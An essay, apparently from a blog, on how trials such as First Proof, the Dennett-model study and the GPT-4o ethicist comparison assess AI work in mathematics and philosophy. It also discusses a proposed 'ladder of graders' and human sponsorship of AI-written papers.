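AI can now often produce mathematical proofs that are correct but badly written. Referees who scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately found nine of ProofCouncil's ten proofs correct, but gave a third of its answers negative scores for exposition. They considered the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers.

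These trials are better evidence of ability than companies' announcements. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions a numerator without a denominator, because nobody knows how many problems the models failed to solve. First Proof reports every system's result on every problem.

Referees can still make mistakes, and they are often not fully confident in their verdicts. When ProofCouncil solved an open problem that one of its developers had submitted, the team sent the proof to three outside experts. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), the experts judged the argument "likely correct", and the developer has since verified most of it with them while preparing a further paper. OpenAI found errors in some of its 722 manuscripts only after releasing them. Researchers who want more certainty can write a proof in Lean.

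### Dennett's answers and a newspaper ethicist's advice

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, collected four answers to each from the model, and had readers try to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. A reader who guessed at random would be right 20% of the time.

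The researchers expected experts on Dennett to pick out his answer about 80% of the time, but 25 experts averaged 51%. Readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well, at 48%. Ordinary participants, who had to pick out the answer by a real philosopher, scored 24%, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. If the experts either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed at random, they recognised it about 39% of the time, since 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 is about 0.51.

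The result was impressive for a model that newer ones have long since surpassed, but the test measured only resemblance to Dennett. Dennett thought that a complete account of what the brain does would explain everything about consciousness, while David Chalmers thinks it would leave out the most important part. Researchers could train a model on each philosopher, and both models might fool the experts even though at least one of the philosophers must be wrong.

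*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), by Danica Dillion and colleagues, measured what readers thought of moral advice. It compared GPT-4o's answers to 50 dilemmas with those of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. About 900 Americans rated the advice, and on average they considered the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

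"Correct" here means that readers thought the advice was correct. Suppose that 70% of readers share the popular view of each of ten dilemmas, and that this view is wrong in three of them. If an adviser always gives the popular answer, 70% of readers will agree with it each time. An adviser who is always right will get 70% agreement on seven dilemmas and 30% on the other three, so its average rating will be lower, at 58%. This may not have happened with GPT-4o, but we couldn't tell from the ratings if it had.

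A text can resemble a philosopher's work and persuade readers, yet still be bad philosophy. For example, an AI might write two elegant pages arguing that, because we can know things only through our senses, we can never know what they are really like. A reader might take the pages for the work of an eighteenth-century philosopher and find them convincing. But the same reasoning would show that, because we can see the Moon only with our eyes, we never see the Moon. The argument is bad, and if most philosophers are right that we can know about the external world, its conclusion is also false.

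A good referee in philosophy could make the point about the Moon, much as the First Proof referees produced a counterexample to the false lemma. Philosophers could therefore run a useful version of First Proof. They could contribute questions they had addressed only in unpublished work, and referees could compare the AI systems' arguments with the philosophers' without knowing who wrote which. The experts who rated objections for Cooper and colleagues came close to agreement after discussing them, so such a trial could probably measure the quality of arguments.

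A philosophy version of First Proof would be much worse at measuring truth. The mathematicians who contributed to First Proof had their own proofs, which other experts had checked. A philosopher who contributed a paper on free will would have only an answer that she believed. If an AI system wrote a well-argued paper for the opposite conclusion, the referees could give it a high score for quality, but they would have no accepted way to decide which paper was right.

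### A ladder of graders

Even if philosophers can judge today's AI, they might not be able to judge a system much better at philosophy than they are. Bentham's Bulldog suggests building up to such a system in stages. Philosophers first grade AI systems on their reasoning, and developers use the grades to improve the systems until they are somewhat better than most philosophers. These systems then grade the next generation, and so on. At every stage, the graders are supposed to reward skill rather than agreement with their own views.

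The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. The blogger's example is Derek Parfit. Many philosophers can see that his work is very good, although few could match it. Mathematics clearly supports the general idea. Schwartz worked on his Möbius band theorem on and off for about four years, but the referees needed only days to judge the AI-written proofs based on it.

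The example of Parfit is less convincing, because philosophers read him knowing his reputation and what others have said about him. Graders on the ladder would be reading new work without that help. They would also need to judge which of two systems was better when both were better than they were. An amateur chess player knows that two grandmasters would both beat her, but she may be unable to tell from their moves which of them is stronger. She can find out by watching them play each other, but there is no equivalent game for two philosophers who are both better than their grader.

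Small errors could add up. Suppose that at each stage the graders have a 90% chance of choosing a system that really is better at philosophy and a 10% chance of choosing one that is only more convincing. The chance of getting through ten stages without a mistake is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A later stage might correct an earlier mistake, but could also make the mistake worse, because a system selected for being convincing may be a poor judge of whether others are merely convincing.

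The AI marker that gave full marks 16 times shows that developers in mathematics face the same danger. But they can keep checking their AI graders against human judgment and Lean. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests AI checkers on 16 proofs from First Proof's June round, in which human referees reported 24 errors. The researchers blocked First Proof's website so that the checkers, which could search the web, couldn't look up the referees' reports. A philosophy grader could be tested against philosophers' verdicts in the same way, but only on work that philosophers can still judge, and the ladder is meant to go beyond such work.

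Bentham's Bulldog admits that recognising good philosophy might at some point stop being easier than producing it, but would be surprised if this happened abruptly. The blogger also suggests running several ladders and trusting the conclusions they converge on. This would be most informative if the ladders started with graders who held different views. Suppose Kantians graded the first systems on one ladder and utilitarians graded those on another. If the systems at the top reached the same moral theory, that would be strong evidence that they had made a real discovery. But if each ladder produced a more brilliant version of its founders' views, the graders had probably been rewarding agreement.

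### What philosophers say

Philosophers who have used AI disagree about how good it is, partly because they have used it for different things and at different times. Noichl's *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* reported in 2024 that when several models debated one another, they were extremely stereotyped and mostly repeated stale commonplaces. Noichl thought AI would be more useful for organising what people had already written, and he mapped a field by using GPT-4o to extract 6,059 distinct positions from 1,025 papers. He also expected predictions about what AI couldn't do to age badly. One of his own examples of its weaknesses was out of date within weeks. He had complained that models couldn't reliably tell him which European countries begin with Q, but a newer model he was using to proofread the essay correctly identified that there are none.

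The most favourable testimony comes from Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought. In an interview Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he said ChatGPT Pro had enormously improved his work on formal philosophy. He was developing a theory of population ethics in which variety has value in itself, so each further copy of the same life adds less. For example, if each copy added half as much value as the one before, a billion identical lives barely worth living would together be worth less than twice as much as one of them.

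MacAskill said that the model let him formalise mathematical parts of the theory that were beyond his own training. This supports the idea that AI's success in mathematics carries over to formal philosophy. It is weaker evidence on whether a model could have come up with the theory, or whether variety has value in itself.

In August 2026, Brian Leiter's philosophy blog published Kaufman's *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*. Some of Kaufman's colleagues had argued that nobody would care how a cure for cancer was discovered, so nobody should care how a philosophical truth was discovered. Kaufman thinks this argument misunderstands philosophy. He compares philosophy to literature, where it matters whose voice we hear, and asks how software can help us understand things that it "cannot feel, see, hear, or care about". He also objects to philosophers sitting alone with Claude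 when they could be talking to colleagues.

The post drew 22 replies. One person who also had doubts about AI wrote that philosophers may benefit from working out a problem themselves, even if a model could do it faster. Others disagreed with Kaufman about the history of philosophy. One wrote that philosophers had helped to establish that slavery is wrong, and someone replied that such agreement could still be reversed. Several people corrected Kaufman's claim that functionalism, the view of the mind that Putnam proposed, had been dead until AI revived it. One pointed out that it was the most popular view among philosophers of mind in Bourget and Chalmers's survey.

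A. B. Jimenez-Cordero gave the most interesting reply, arguing that philosophers accumulate results even if they don't accumulate truths. They know, for example, which objections each theory of mind faces and which versions fail. Much of the work consists of trying objections and variants of theories one after another, and Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to become superhuman at this. That is plausible, since the work closely resembles searching for counterexamples in mathematics, at which AI already excels. But someone still has to judge which objections succeed, and the number of combinations is only part of what makes that difficult.

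These replies are better evidence about what philosophers value than about what AI can do. If Kaufman is right that a philosopher's voice and history are part of the point of philosophy, a blind trial would leave out something important even if the AI scored perfectly.

### Human sponsors for AI-written papers

Philosophy journals already try to ignore who wrote a paper. In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt build on this practice to argue that journals should strongly consider publishing excellent papers written by AI. They imagine Bob, who wakes up to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. They say a journal should publish it because a journal's main purpose is to spread excellent philosophy, however it was produced.

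Under one proposal, each AI-written paper would need at least one human sponsor. For example, two logicians, Laura and Bill, might ask a model to survey a large literature in an original way. They would check the manuscript and its citations as carefully as they would their own work, then submit it openly as AI-written and vouch for it. The journal would then referee it as usual. To avoid too many submissions, journals could cap the number of these papers they accept each year, let each philosopher sponsor only one a year, or require three sponsors per paper. They could also bar sponsors from submitting their own work to the same journal for a year.

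Eva and colleagues expect AI to be especially good at noticing when philosophers are talking past each other or have overlooked a possible view. But they don't want AI to take over the refereeing, because "AI philosophy" might drift away from anything people care about. The ladder of graders has the same risk, since people would judge only the systems on its lowest rung.

The argument sets aside whether AI can avoid plagiarism, and the First Proof referees showed how much trouble plagiarism could cause. Experts easily recognised Schwartz's notation because his theorem was well known, but a sponsor might not recognise an argument borrowed from an obscure paper on Aristotle. Limits on submissions would also help here, because a philosopher who can sponsor only one paper a year has time to look for its sources and a reason to be careful.

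Mathematicians have taken similar steps. The Insider's *OpenAI отчиталась о десяти математических прорывах новой модели Astra* reports that in June the International Mathematical Union endorsed the Leiden Declaration. The declaration asks researchers to disclose their use of AI, to keep people responsible for correctness, and not to let press releases replace refereeing. Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack* reports that when OpenAI published ten results in August, its staff said the model had generated the arguments but they took responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

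OpenAI's staff could support that promise with Lean versions of the proofs. If Laura and Bill sponsored a paper on free will, they could check its citations and whether its conclusions followed from its premises, but they would have to judge for themselves whether the premises were true.
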